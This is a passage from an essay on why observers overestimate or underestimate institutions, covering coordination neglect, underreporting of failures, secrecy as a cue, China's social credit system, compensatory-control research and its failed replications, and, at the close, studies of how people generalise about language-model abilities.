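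People tend to overestimate joint probabilities like these. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published experiments in which participants chose between bets. Most preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. But the probability of seven reds in a row is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 for the single draw. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people start from the 90% chance of one success and reduce it too little.

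A bet at 0.48 is barely worse than a bet at 0.50, so this choice is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. Participants also erred the other way when they needed only one success. They preferred the single draw at 0.50 to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, although that bet wins with probability 0.52. If people judge adversaries the same way, they will overrate one whose plan has many steps that must all succeed and underrate one who can try many times and has to succeed only once.

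### How organisations reduce these losses

The formulas leave out what most large organisations do to reduce the problem. If everyone on the software company's team of 151 had needed to consult everyone else, the team would have needed 11,325 links. In a strict hierarchy, where everyone below the head reports to one superior, it would have needed only 150. But a message from one branch of a hierarchy to another has to pass through several people, any of whom may delay or misread it.

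Modular design also reduces the number of links by dividing the work so that people in one part need to know only a few agreed facts about the others. If 12 people form three teams of four, and one member of each team deals with the other teams, the number of links falls from 66 to 21. Staats and colleagues suggest that modularity might reduce or even remove the team scaling fallacy, but they did not test this.

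Redundancy can greatly increase the probability of success. If each of 200 parts has an equally reliable backup, the probability that at least one part in every pair works is 0.98, compared with 0.13 without backups. A plan without backups that can survive the loss of any five parts also succeeds with probability 0.98. But the backups have to fail independently. A second fuel truck helps little if it has to use the same blocked road as the first.

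Rehearsal makes each part more reliable. If it raises each part's reliability from 0.99 to 0.999, the plan with 200 necessary parts succeeds with probability 0.82. Shared experience also gives people reason to trust one another, which the players in the large groups lacked. None of Weber's groups that began with 12 players coordinated above the lowest number. When he began with two players and gradually added others who had seen the earlier results, several groups did better, and some reached the best outcome. Adding players who had not seen those results did not help.

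Armies, ministries and large companies usually have a hierarchy, some reserves and years of shared practice, so observers who assume they can coordinate are often right. Observers who apply the formulas to these institutions without adjustment will underrate them. The adjustment depends on the task and on whether the people doing it have had a chance to rehearse, which many Russian units in 2022 had not.

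### From small teams to a distant government

None of these experimenters asked people to judge a distant government. To apply their findings to one, we have to assume that people who overlook coordination in a Lego team also overlook it in a state.

The finding about team size may carry over better than some others. Much of the research on optimistic forecasts concerns people's own projects. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take (the planning fallacy), but Staats and colleagues note that outsiders do not seem to make this error about other people's work. Outsiders did commit the team scaling fallacy, however, so it doesn't depend on wanting a project to succeed. The builders also committed it, which may help explain why the leaders in the Samoan dispute overrated the discipline of their own agents too.

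The differences are also large. The students estimated how much labour a simple task would take, whereas someone watching a foreign government usually wants to know whether a plan exists and whether it will work. Someone can underestimate the labour without overestimating the chance of success, because a government can often spend more money or accept a delay. People also have opinions about bureaucracy, and someone who thinks all large organisations are wasteful may overestimate how much effort coordination takes.

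Experience might correct the error. It seems largely to have done so at the software company, where the sales staff could compare each estimate with the hours that engineers actually worked. An intelligence analyst who has followed one ministry for 20 years may know which of its departments refuse to cooperate, but may wait decades for the records and may never learn how much effort a successful operation took.

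To test directly whether coordination neglect makes governments look more capable than they are, researchers could ask people to forecast the success of several plans by foreign governments that differ only in how many agencies must work together. They could then compare the forecasts with how often similar plans had succeeded. If people gave a plan for ten agencies almost the same chance as a plan for two, while the real success rate fell sharply, that would be good evidence of the effect. The comparison would have to include plans that governments abandoned early, which are much harder to find than completed ones.

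## Seeing results and missing failures

Researchers have trouble finding the plans that governments abandoned, and the public hears even less about them. An observer who reasons well and has no wish to flatter a government can still overestimate it, because outsiders see only a selected sample of what it does.

Suppose an agency runs 100 operations and 40 of them succeed. If outsiders hear about 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they will know of 32 successes and 12 failures, and a careful observer will estimate a success rate of 73%. If they hear about 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, the same observer will estimate 14%. In general, the odds of success among the cases people hear about equal the true odds multiplied by the reporting rate for successes divided by the reporting rate for failures. An observer who knew the ratio of these rates could correct for it, but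 outsiders seldom know it, whether they are judging a foreign ministry or judging an AI system from demonstrations its maker chose.

### The failure gap

Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *The Failure Gap*, tested whether people know how often things go wrong. About 3,000 people took part (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*). In the first studies, participants estimated failure rates in more than 30 domains, from crime and health care to relationships, and the researchers compared the answers with official statistics. On average, failures occurred about 61% of the time, while people guessed about 41% (erman, *Mind the Failure Gap*).

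Some of the largest errors concerned institutions. People thought American airport screeners missed about 14% of weapons, when the true figure was closer to 70%. They thought 35% of American college students failed to graduate on time, when the true figure was about 64%. The smallest error, which may be the most telling, concerned the National Hockey League. Participants in *The Failure Gap* estimated that its teams lose 44% of their games, although every game has one winner and one loser.

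The researchers chose the domains, and a different list would have given a different average. People also tend to pull their estimates of any proportion toward the middle, which may explain some of the gap, but this tendency could not bring 61% below 50%. Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues asked some participants about successes instead, to check that the error was specific to failure.

The airport figure is less certain than it looks because such numbers usually come from undercover testers who are trying to get weapons through, and screeners may do better with a passenger who has forgotten about a gun. Still, the tests were well publicized. Bach (2017) reported in *Fortune* that screeners had failed about 80% of the time in one undercover operation and 95% in another two years earlier. People still thought screeners found about six in seven weapons.

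To explain the gap, Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues searched about 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews, and found that failures were underrepresented. For example, common painkillers give no meaningful relief to about half the people who take them, but fewer than 4% of reviews on large shopping sites rate them below four stars. In experiments, favourable reviews of one painkiller lowered people's average estimate of how often it failed from 30% to 7%. The gap narrowed when people saw information that reflected the true rate of failure.

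Failures can go unreported even when nobody is trying to hide them. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020), in *Hidden failures*, showed this with a game in which three boxes contained a loss of one cent, a gain of 20 cents and a gain of 80 cents. Players learned where the loss and the 20 cents were, and could reveal one of these locations to the next player. A player told where the loss is can pick one of the other two boxes and win 50 cents on average. A player told where the 20 cents are can take them, or gamble on the other boxes for an average of 39.5 cents. Revealing the loss is therefore more helpful, but many players revealed the small win, even though their choices were anonymous and picking an unlucky box was not embarrassing. The researchers concluded that people often don't realise a failure contains useful information. Teachers, too, were less willing to share what they had learned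 from failures than from successes.

*Hidden failures* also reports that since 1851 the *New York Times* had published about 596,000 articles with the word "success" and 370,000 with "failure". Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe this as twice as many, but the ratio is about 1.6. The count is weaker evidence than the experiments because an article can describe a failure without using the word.

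Fiction probably adds to the effect, since television detectives nearly always find the culprit. *Crime and the Mythology of Police* (2021) calls it a myth that police regularly solve crimes. In 2019, American police cleared about 46% of the violent crimes they knew of and 17% of the property crimes, according to the FBI.

People who do hear about a failure may assume that someone has since fixed the problem. Across 11 studies in *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024), participants overestimated how often people recover from a failure, for example by passing a professional exam on the second attempt. The studies were about individuals, but people may make the same assumption about a government that promises to learn its lesson. After the 2017 airport tests, the screening agency said it took the findings very seriously, and it may have, but screeners in those tests had still missed most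 of the weapons two years after the earlier test.

Learning the true rates changed some people's views on policy. One in five educators withdrew their support for school suspensions after learning how many students break the rules each year, and voters became less supportive of mass incarceration. These results concern how harshly to treat people who fail. They don't show whether someone who learns how often screeners miss weapons will become more sceptical of another agency's claims.

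### Secrecy as a sign of quality

People seem to take government secrecy as a sign of quality, though it ought to leave outsiders unsure how good the hidden work is. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information described as secret than to public information.

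The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favoured intervention and the National Security Council opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the State Department's paper had been classified and the council's had always been public, and told others the reverse, so each text appeared under both labels. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 11, people rated the information's quality at 7.46 on average when they thought it had been secret and 6.93 when they thought it had been public. The effect is small, about a twentieth of the scale, but participants could read the whole paper and judge it for themselves, which outsiders usually can't do with secret work.

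The third experiment is the most relevant to institutions. Participants read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, then learned that the council had used it to make decisions. Those who believed the memo had been secret rated it as more accurate and useful. They also thought the council had acted more wisely, as the researchers explained in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article.

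Whether this is a mistake depends on how good secret information is. A comment on Richey's post signed Dick Heuer, apparently the former CIA analyst who wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, objected that a preference for classified reports is a bias only if unclassified ones are more likely to be right. That condition seems too strict, because the preference would also be a mistake if both kinds were equally reliable. But classified reports may be better. A government may classify a report because it draws on a source that no newspaper has. *The Blessings of Secrecy*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that secrecy may also lead to better decisions, because officials and advisers can speak more frankly in private. The experiments show that people use secrecy as a cue. This cue can be useful, but it is misleading where officials classify documents out of habit or to avoid embarrassment.

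Officials can also reveal part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that when unnamed officials speak to the press about military action, the public may infer that the policy is succeeding and become more willing to support it. An official who leaks selectively can benefit from secrecy while choosing which results people see. People can also use secrecy to explain why evidence of a plan is missing.

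### How scattered agencies come to look like a state

The sociologist Philip Abrams thought that official secrets often turned out to be trivial once they became public. In *Notes on the Difficulty of Studying the State*, written in 1977, he distinguished two things that people call "the state". One is the collection of government institutions, such as ministries, courts, police and armies, which often have conflicting aims. The other is the idea of a single entity that acts through them. Abrams accepted that the institutions were real and powerful but denied that this entity existed. He called the state "the unified symbol of an actual disunity" and thought that its apparent unity made the use of power look more legitimate.

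Timothy Mitchell (1991) argued in *The Limits of the State* that ordinary practices produce a "state effect", in which the state seems to exist apart from the people and routines that make it up. At a national border, workers put up fences, officials issue and inspect passports, and customs officers search bags under laws that other people wrote. To a traveller, all this looks like the work of a single country. The traveller sees the uniforms and the passport stamp, but not the arguments between departments over who should pay for the computers.

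Neither Abrams nor Mitchell measured what travellers or citizens believe. They explain how the impression of unity could arise, but not how often it is wrong. The impression is partly right at a border, where a passport officer may be able to stop a traveller on a warrant that a court in another city issued that morning. That takes coordination among agencies, but the traveller would be wrong to assume that the same agencies work together as closely on everything else.

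Organisations also write documents that make them look in control. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle, including nuclear war and very large oil spills. He called them fantasy documents. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The oil companies had promised in their contingency plan that equipment would reach a spill within about five hours, but it took more than twelve. Faster arrival would have had a limited effect, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill of that size in open water.

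Clarke argued that planners often make such a disaster seem manageable by comparing it with something they have handled before. For instance, they may treat a huge spill as a small one that needs more boats. This resembles the coordination neglect Heath and Staudenmayer described. The plan reassures regulators and the public, and sometimes the organisation's own managers come to believe it.

A hospital's plan for a bus crash need not be a fantasy, because its staff have treated many injured people and can rehearse. Clarke also chose plans for events that were rare or had gone badly, and people seldom write books about plans that work smoothly. His cases show that an organization can have an impressive plan without being able to carry it out, but we can't infer from them how common this is.

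### China's social credit system

In June 2014 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published an outline for building a "social credit system" by 2020. It set goals for honesty in government, business, social life and the courts, and assigned tasks to many ministries and local governments. Foreign journalists began to describe a single system that would watch all citizens and score each one. In December 2016 *The Economist* ran the headline "China invents the digital totalitarian state". In October 2018 the American vice-president, Mike Pence, said that China's rulers aimed to have an "Orwellian system" in place by 2020 that would control virtually every part of human life.

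Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translated many of the documents, repeatedly pointed out that the outline did not propose a single score for every citizen. Many foreign accounts had treated programmes run by different organisations as one system. Chinese courts kept a blacklist of people who had not complied with judgments, usually by failing to pay a debt, and stopped them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong province, tried giving residents points for good behaviour. Sesame Credit did give people a score, but it was an optional commercial service that an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba offered to its customers. A high score brought benefits such as renting without a deposit.

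In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee found that the system was a fragmented set of programmes that dealt mainly with companies and relied much less on advanced technology than foreign accounts had suggested. No national score for citizens had appeared by the 2020 deadline, and the government did not propose one in the draft social credit law it published in 2022.

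The foreign accounts were right that China's leaders wanted to monitor and punish more kinds of misconduct, but they overestimated how coordinated and capable the programmes were. Selection helps explain why. A journalist abroad could easily find the State Council's outline, but would have had to look much harder to learn that two city departments could not combine their records. In 2010 Suining county, in Jiangsu province, had tried scoring its residents, and Chinese state media attacked the scheme, but few foreign readers heard about it. Selection can't explain why some writers thought the outline included a universal score when it didn't.

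China's social credit system was fragmented, but it still did harm, and the government could coordinate. By the end of 2018, according to a Chinese government report, the authorities had stopped people from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times. Ticket sellers only had to check a customer's identity number against a list, so this did not require a score or a central computer with complete records on everyone. In Xinjiang, police used a far more integrated system. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the police's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and described a platform that gathered many kinds of personal data and flagged people for investigation. Someone who knew only that social credit was fragmented would have badly underestimated what the same government was doing in Xinjiang.

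### When people hear mostly about failures

Journalists also select in the opposite direction, favoring failures over successes. They rarely report that the post arrived or that the tap water was safe, but a lost sack of ballots or a contaminated reservoir can stay in the news for weeks. People who follow the news may therefore underrate an agency that works well almost every day.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, shows that dramatic events can distort estimates in this way. People overestimated how many Americans died from dramatic causes such as tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Views of crime are another example. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys from 1993 onward, at least 60% of American adults said there was more crime in the country than the year before, although crime was falling for most of that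 time.

Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues also found a reversal. After the #MeToo movement, in which large numbers of women spoke publicly about sexual harassment and assault, people overestimated how common sexual misconduct was. The same participants underestimated how many women had heart disease or cancer. This suggests that people's estimates depend on how much people talk about a particular kind of failure. Two rounds of bad headlines about airport screening were apparently not enough to correct people's estimates of how often it fails.

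On average, the failure gap studies suggest overestimation, but most of their domains did not test a government's competence. Surveys of trust in government can't settle the matter either, because a scandal over something an agency did successfully can make people trust it less while making it look more competent. When Americans learned in 2013 that the National Security Agency had secretly been collecting their phone records, they had good reason to trust it less and to think it more capable than they had supposed.

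The direction of the error may depend on how familiar the institution is. *Bureaucratic Encounters* (Daniel Katz and colleagues, 1975) surveyed Americans about their dealings with government agencies. Most were satisfied with how an agency had treated them but had a lower opinion of agencies in general. They had some experience to compare with the agencies' reputation. A reader in London who has never dealt with a Chinese county government has to rely on whichever plans and scandals someone has translated.

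## Wanting someone to be in control

Several psychologists have argued that people see power and planning in the world partly because they need to, since a world that somebody controls is less frightening than one in which things just happen. This need may give some observers a stake in whether an institution is competent, whereas a reader who misjudges a Chinese county government because of what someone chose to translate may not care.

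The best-known version of this idea is compensatory control, the hypothesis that people who feel they lack control come to believe more strongly that some outside agent has it. Suppose a man loses his job when the factory where he works closes. He feels less able to direct his own life, which reminds him that things can happen at random, and he finds that hard to bear. He can't reopen the factory, but he can restore some sense of order by believing that someone is behind events. That could be God, the government or a foreign power that set out to ruin his industry, since according to the hypothesis the agent doesn't have to be on his side.

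### Remembering a loss of control

Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008), in *God and the Government*, tested this by asking some people to describe a good event from the past few months that they had controlled completely, and others to describe one they had not controlled at all. Asking only for good events made it less likely that a bad mood would explain the results. Some participants then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls events in the universe. Those who had recalled a lack of control gave higher ratings. Others answered questions about God as a creator, and their answers showed no such difference, which suggests that participants wanted a controller and not just religious comfort. But each group had only nine people.

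The same paper extended the idea to governments. Lowering people's sense of control made them defend their social and political system more. Across 67 nations, people who felt less control over their lives also favoured government control more. This last result is weak evidence about perceived competence, because someone who feels helpless may want more help even from a government they consider mediocre.

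Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, argued that losing control makes people see patterns of every kind, including conspiracies. In one of their six experiments, 25 people recalled a threatening situation that they either had or hadn't controlled, then looked at ten pictures of random dots. Those who recalled a lack of control saw images in an average of 2.92 pictures, compared with 0.92 for the others. The group that recalled a lack of control also rated a conspiracy as more likely (4.42 compared with 3.50) in ambiguous stories, such as one about a worker who misses a promotion after an increase in emails.

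Another of these experiments tested whether discomfort led people to see false images and conspiracies. After participants recalled a lack of control, Whitson and Galinsky had some of them reflect on a value that mattered to them, which tends to make people feel better about themselves. These participants saw no more false images or conspiracies than people who had done no memory task.

Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small but thought the consistent results made up for it. That consistency is a reason for doubt. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Of the paper's ten main comparisons, nine had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and the other had 0.09. A real effect would normally produce some much smaller values too. Results can bunch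 like this when researchers keep the analyses that worked, even if they don't mean to mislead anyone.

### Why an enemy might be comforting

The anthropologist Ernest Becker suggested in *Angel in Armor* (1969) that focusing anger on a powerful foe reduces fear. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that people can define and analyse an enemy, and perhaps defeat it.

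*An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) tested this in four studies. In the first, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after a reminder of dangers in the world. In the second, run around the 2008 American presidential election, lowering people's sense of control over such dangers strengthened their belief that the candidate they opposed was conspiring to win. In the third, people were especially likely to attribute influence to an enemy when society seemed disordered, as one would expect if a stable government had been giving them the sense of order they needed.

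The fourth study is the most important for the theory because it tested whether the belief helps. After a threat to their sense of control, people who thought about an enemy of uncertain power felt less at risk and more in control. But Jolley and Douglas found that people who had read about vaccine conspiracies felt more powerless than people who had read arguments against them. The effect may depend on whether the enemy makes people angry. Motro and Sullivan propose in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* that anger at an enemy and anxiety about a threat jointly affect how much control people feel.

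A wish for reassurance could also lead people to underrate an enemy. The British officials who thought in 1939 that Germany's economy was already at its limit had an obvious reason to hope this was true. If fear can make an adversary look either stronger or weaker, the theory can explain any mistake unless it specifies in advance when each effect will occur.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

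In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They published their methods and planned analysis in advance, and Aaron Kay, who had led the original research, was a co-author. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dutch participants who had recalled a lack of control rated their belief in a controlling God at 2.55 on average, compared with 2.76 for those who had recalled having control. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. After adjusting for how religious each participant was, the results were more probable if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, by a factor of about 5 in the Netherlands and about 11 in the United States.

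The memory task may be the problem, because someone who recalls a good event they did not control, such as an unexpected gift, may not feel helpless at all. Two experiments in *Lacking Control*, a short 2011 paper, suggest that it matters whether the circumstances are good or bad. People who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more false patterns, but people who lacked control in good circumstances saw far fewer than those with full control.

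The results in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) are harder to explain this way. Participants could recall a bad event, and the first of the six studies confirmed that the task lowered their sense of control, but their belief in conspiracies was, if anything, slightly lower too. Another study separated theories about a controlling agent, such as the claim that governments manipulate the weather, from theories without one, such as the claim that there is a secret alien base in Antarctica. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in either kind. When the researchers combined five of the studies, the average effect was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: −0.20 to 0.13).

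Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, also found no effect across seven experiments. Besides conspiracy beliefs, they measured magical thinking, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect an agent.

The early studies were probably too small to detect an effect of ordinary size. Stojanov and colleagues estimated that if the true effect was of a size typical for psychology, one of Whitson and Galinsky's experiments had a 17% chance of detecting it and one by Sullivan and colleagues had an 18% chance. When studies this small all report success, unsuccessful ones have probably gone unpublished. Someone who reads only the published studies is then like someone who hears about an agency's successes but not its failures.

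The meta-analyses are less one-sided. In 2015 Landau, Kay and Whitson combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between loss of control and various ways of seeking order. Van Elk and Lodder corrected an apparent coding error and adjusted for publication bias, which reduced the correlation to about 0.19. Such adjustments can't fully make up for missing studies. A later meta-analysis by Stojanov and Halberstadt covered 23 studies of conspiracy beliefs alone and found a small effect that was not statistically significant.

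Some newer experiments have found positive results. In *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, Mao, Zeng and colleagues ran several studies in China, one of which used monkeypox as the threat. They found that a health threat was linked to belief in conspiracies by other groups, partly because people became too ready to detect an agent. But losing control is only one of the ways a virus frightens people.

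The best-supported finding is that people who generally feel less in control tend to believe more in conspiracies. In the two studies where Stojanov and colleagues measured this, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.22, so differences in perceived control accounted for about 5% of the variation in belief. Hoogeveen and colleagues found a similar relationship with belief in a controlling God in the United States, but not in the Netherlands. Lasting helplessness may have effects that a short writing task can't reproduce. Alternatively, stress or anxiety may cause both low perceived control and conspiracy belief, or believing in conspiracies may make people feel helpless.

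Real events could provide a stronger test, but they are hard to interpret. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes a study by Kay and colleagues of Malaysian students two weeks before and two weeks after the 2008 general election. The researchers expected the uncertainty before the vote to lower faith in the government and raise belief in a controlling God, and they reported that pattern. But the study had no comparison group, and the ruling coalition lost the two-thirds majority it had held for decades, so Malaysian politics may well have been less settled after the election than before.

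### Trusting the government and not wanting to know

In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay studied something closer to perceived competence. They proposed that people who don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government, so they trust it more and then avoid information that might undermine that trust. In one of their five studies, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complicated description of the economy. Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy and were less interested in learning about it.

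This response is strange, because a complicated economy should be harder for the government to manage too, but it can also be sensible. A patient who doesn't understand a disease has good reason to rely on a doctor, and may gain little from reading medical journals. Avoiding information is harder to defend when people specifically avoid bad news, as Shepherd and Kay thought they did. In another study, people who felt they knew little about oil supplies were more reluctant to learn about them when a shortage seemed close. People who avoid bad news will hear about even fewer of a government's failures than the news reports.

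None of the failed replications tested this chain from ignorance to trust. Still, 58 people is a small sample, and the research comes from the same group and period as the experiments that later failed to replicate. The proposed chain is plausible but needs a larger test.

### Suspicion of powerful groups

People who think a drug company hid a cure often also think a secret service arranged an assassination. Roland Imhoff and Martin Bruder (2014), in *Speaking (Un-)Truth to Power*, attributed this to a conspiracy mentality, a general political attitude of suspicion toward powerful groups. People with a strong conspiracy mentality disliked groups they saw as powerful, whereas authoritarianism and a preference for social hierarchy went with prejudice against groups with little power.

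Conspiracy mentality differs from compensatory control in how people feel about powerful institutions. A person who needs someone to be in charge might admire a strong government, while a person with a strong conspiracy mentality would fear it. Both may overestimate what the government can do, but only the first has an obvious reason to find its power comforting.

A high score on a conspiracy mentality scale doesn't mean someone is mistaken. One widely used questionnaire includes the statements that politicians usually hide the real motives for their decisions and that important things happen that the public never hears about. A well-informed person could reasonably agree with both. The questionnaire also includes the much stronger claim that secret organisations greatly influence politics. Two people can therefore get the same total score with very different beliefs about how well anyone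 can coordinate.

### Can an institution be both powerful and inept?

People who believe in conspiracies sometimes describe the same government as able to hide an enormous plot and unable to run a post office. Umberto Eco observed in his essay *Ur-Fascism* (1995) that fascists similarly portray their enemies as both too strong and too weak.

In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported what looked like evidence of this kind of inconsistency. Among 137 students, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her own death also believed more strongly that someone had murdered her. In a second study, with 102 participants, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid in 2011 also believed more strongly that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues attributed both results to a broader belief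 that the authorities were covering something up.

A correlation can't show that the same people believed both theories, although many readers took this one to mean that. Suppose 100 people rate two incompatible theories from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Eighty give both theories a 1. Ten give the first theory a 5 and the second a 3, and the remaining ten do the reverse. Nobody thinks both theories are probably true, yet the correlation between the ratings is 0.76. It arises because the 20 suspicious people give both theories higher ratings than the other 80 do, even though the correlation among those 20 is −1.

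Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Just Dead, Not Alive* and supported it with data from several thousand people. The positive correlations came largely from participants who rejected both of two contradictory theories, and few people believed both.

Wood and colleagues were probably right that distrust of the official story connects the theory that someone was murdered with the theory that they faked their death, but this doesn't require anyone to contradict themselves. A detective who discovers that the official account of a death is false should take both possibilities more seriously, even though at most one of them happened.

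These studies also didn't test whether people think an institution is both powerful and inept. Those beliefs can be consistent, because an organisation can be good at one task and bad at another. The National Security Agency kept its collection of phone records secret for years, yet failed to stop a contractor, Edward Snowden, from copying and leaking its documents. The beliefs conflict when a single plan requires both. Someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings has to explain how it kept thousands of employees quiet but overlooked mistakes in the photographs that an amateur could spot.

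Stojanov and colleagues came close to testing how people combine the two ideas. Some participants read about the American government's well-organised response to Hurricane Irma in 2017, and others read about its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in conspiracies averaged 4.06 after the Irma story and 4.11 after the Katrina story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading about a badly run rescue apparently didn't make people doubt that a large plot could be carried out. They may think that hiding things and rescuing people take different abilities, or one short passage may not have been enough to change a general attitude.

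### Distrust that comes from experience

People can also distrust powerful institutions because those institutions have mistreated them, which can explain their suspicion without a hidden wish for order. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men what disease they had and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018) compared groups of men before and after the public learned of the study in 1972. It estimated that the news reduced the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, because Black men came to trust doctors less and saw them less often.

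Sinan Alper's *There Are Higher Levels of Conspiracy Beliefs in More Corrupt Countries* (2023) reports a similar pattern across countries. The comparison can't prove that corruption causes the beliefs, since corrupt countries are often also poorer and less equal. But people who live where officials regularly take bribes have good reason to expect secret deals.

Some research on compensatory control may have counted realistic suspicion as a symptom of feeling powerless. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, found that reminding people of control they had made them less likely to believe in conspiracies. The conspiracies concerned a new metro line in Amsterdam, and one was that construction companies had paid members of the city council. As Stojanov and colleagues object, that is ordinary corruption, not a secret group ruling the world.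 The metro line was also years late and far over budget, so residents could wonder where the money had gone without feeling helpless.

It is hard to say in advance which suspicions are reasonable. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* describes research that used invented conspiracies, both plausible and implausible. One of the implausible ones had a government staging a terrorist attack to frighten voters. Most such accusations are false, but German forces did stage an attack on a German radio station in 1939 to help justify invading Poland.

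The two explanations make different predictions. If distrust satisfies a need for order, it should rise when people lose control over something unrelated, such as their health. If it comes from experience, people should direct it mainly at the institutions that harmed them and relax it when those institutions improve. The failed replications count against the first prediction, at least for brief losses of control. The second has trouble explaining why people high in conspiracy mentality tend to suspect drug companies, secret services and banks alike, since few people have been harmed by all three. Even so, someone who has caught one institution lying may reasonably become more suspicious of others.

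Being abused by an institution can justify distrusting it without justifying a belief that it is highly competent. Public Health Service doctors published papers about the Tuskegee study in medical journals from 1936 onwards, and for many years almost no one who read them objected, so the study did not need perfect secrecy to continue for decades.

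## Judging what an AI system can do

An AI system should be easier for an outsider to judge than a foreign ministry, because anyone can test the system by asking it questions, while an outsider has to rely on other people's reports about the ministry. But someone who has tried ten questions still has to guess how well the system would answer others, and people tend to guess as they would about another person.

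Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train them further to follow instructions.

### From one answer to the next

A teacher can assume that a student who solves university physics problems can also add fractions, because people learn fractions first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks.

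For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise.

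The models of the time often broke this pattern. Meta's model Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about income and spending. People who saw this became more confident that it could work out a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also solved a puzzle that involved tracking which footballer was playing in which position, then failed an almost identical one.

A more capable model can lead its user into more mistakes. Suppose a narrow model can do only arithmetic, while a broad model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who has seen the broad model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If she gives it 100 questions of each kind, it will get 100 of the 300 wrong. If she trusts the narrow model only with arithmetic, it will make no mistakes. She is worse off with the broad model if the 100 wrong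 answers do more harm than the 100 extra right answers do good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score (0.569 out of 1) for a user willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but the worst (0.379) for a user who needed to be 99% sure. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

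A difference of 0.013 is weak evidence for this, especially from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The expectations were also BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer from an unnamed model. Someone who had used GPT-4 every day for a month might have judged its abilities much more accurately.

### One intelligence or several

People also seem to expect an AI system to be about equally good at different things. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "general intelligence bias", in which people see an AI system as a single, unified intelligence even when the evidence suggests otherwise. The idea comes from an experiment that Kelly, Kumar and colleagues ran in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023).

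In that experiment, 203 American online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. A third of them never learned the real scores. On average, they thought the other person had got 0.8 more questions right than they had, and the AI system 3.0 more.

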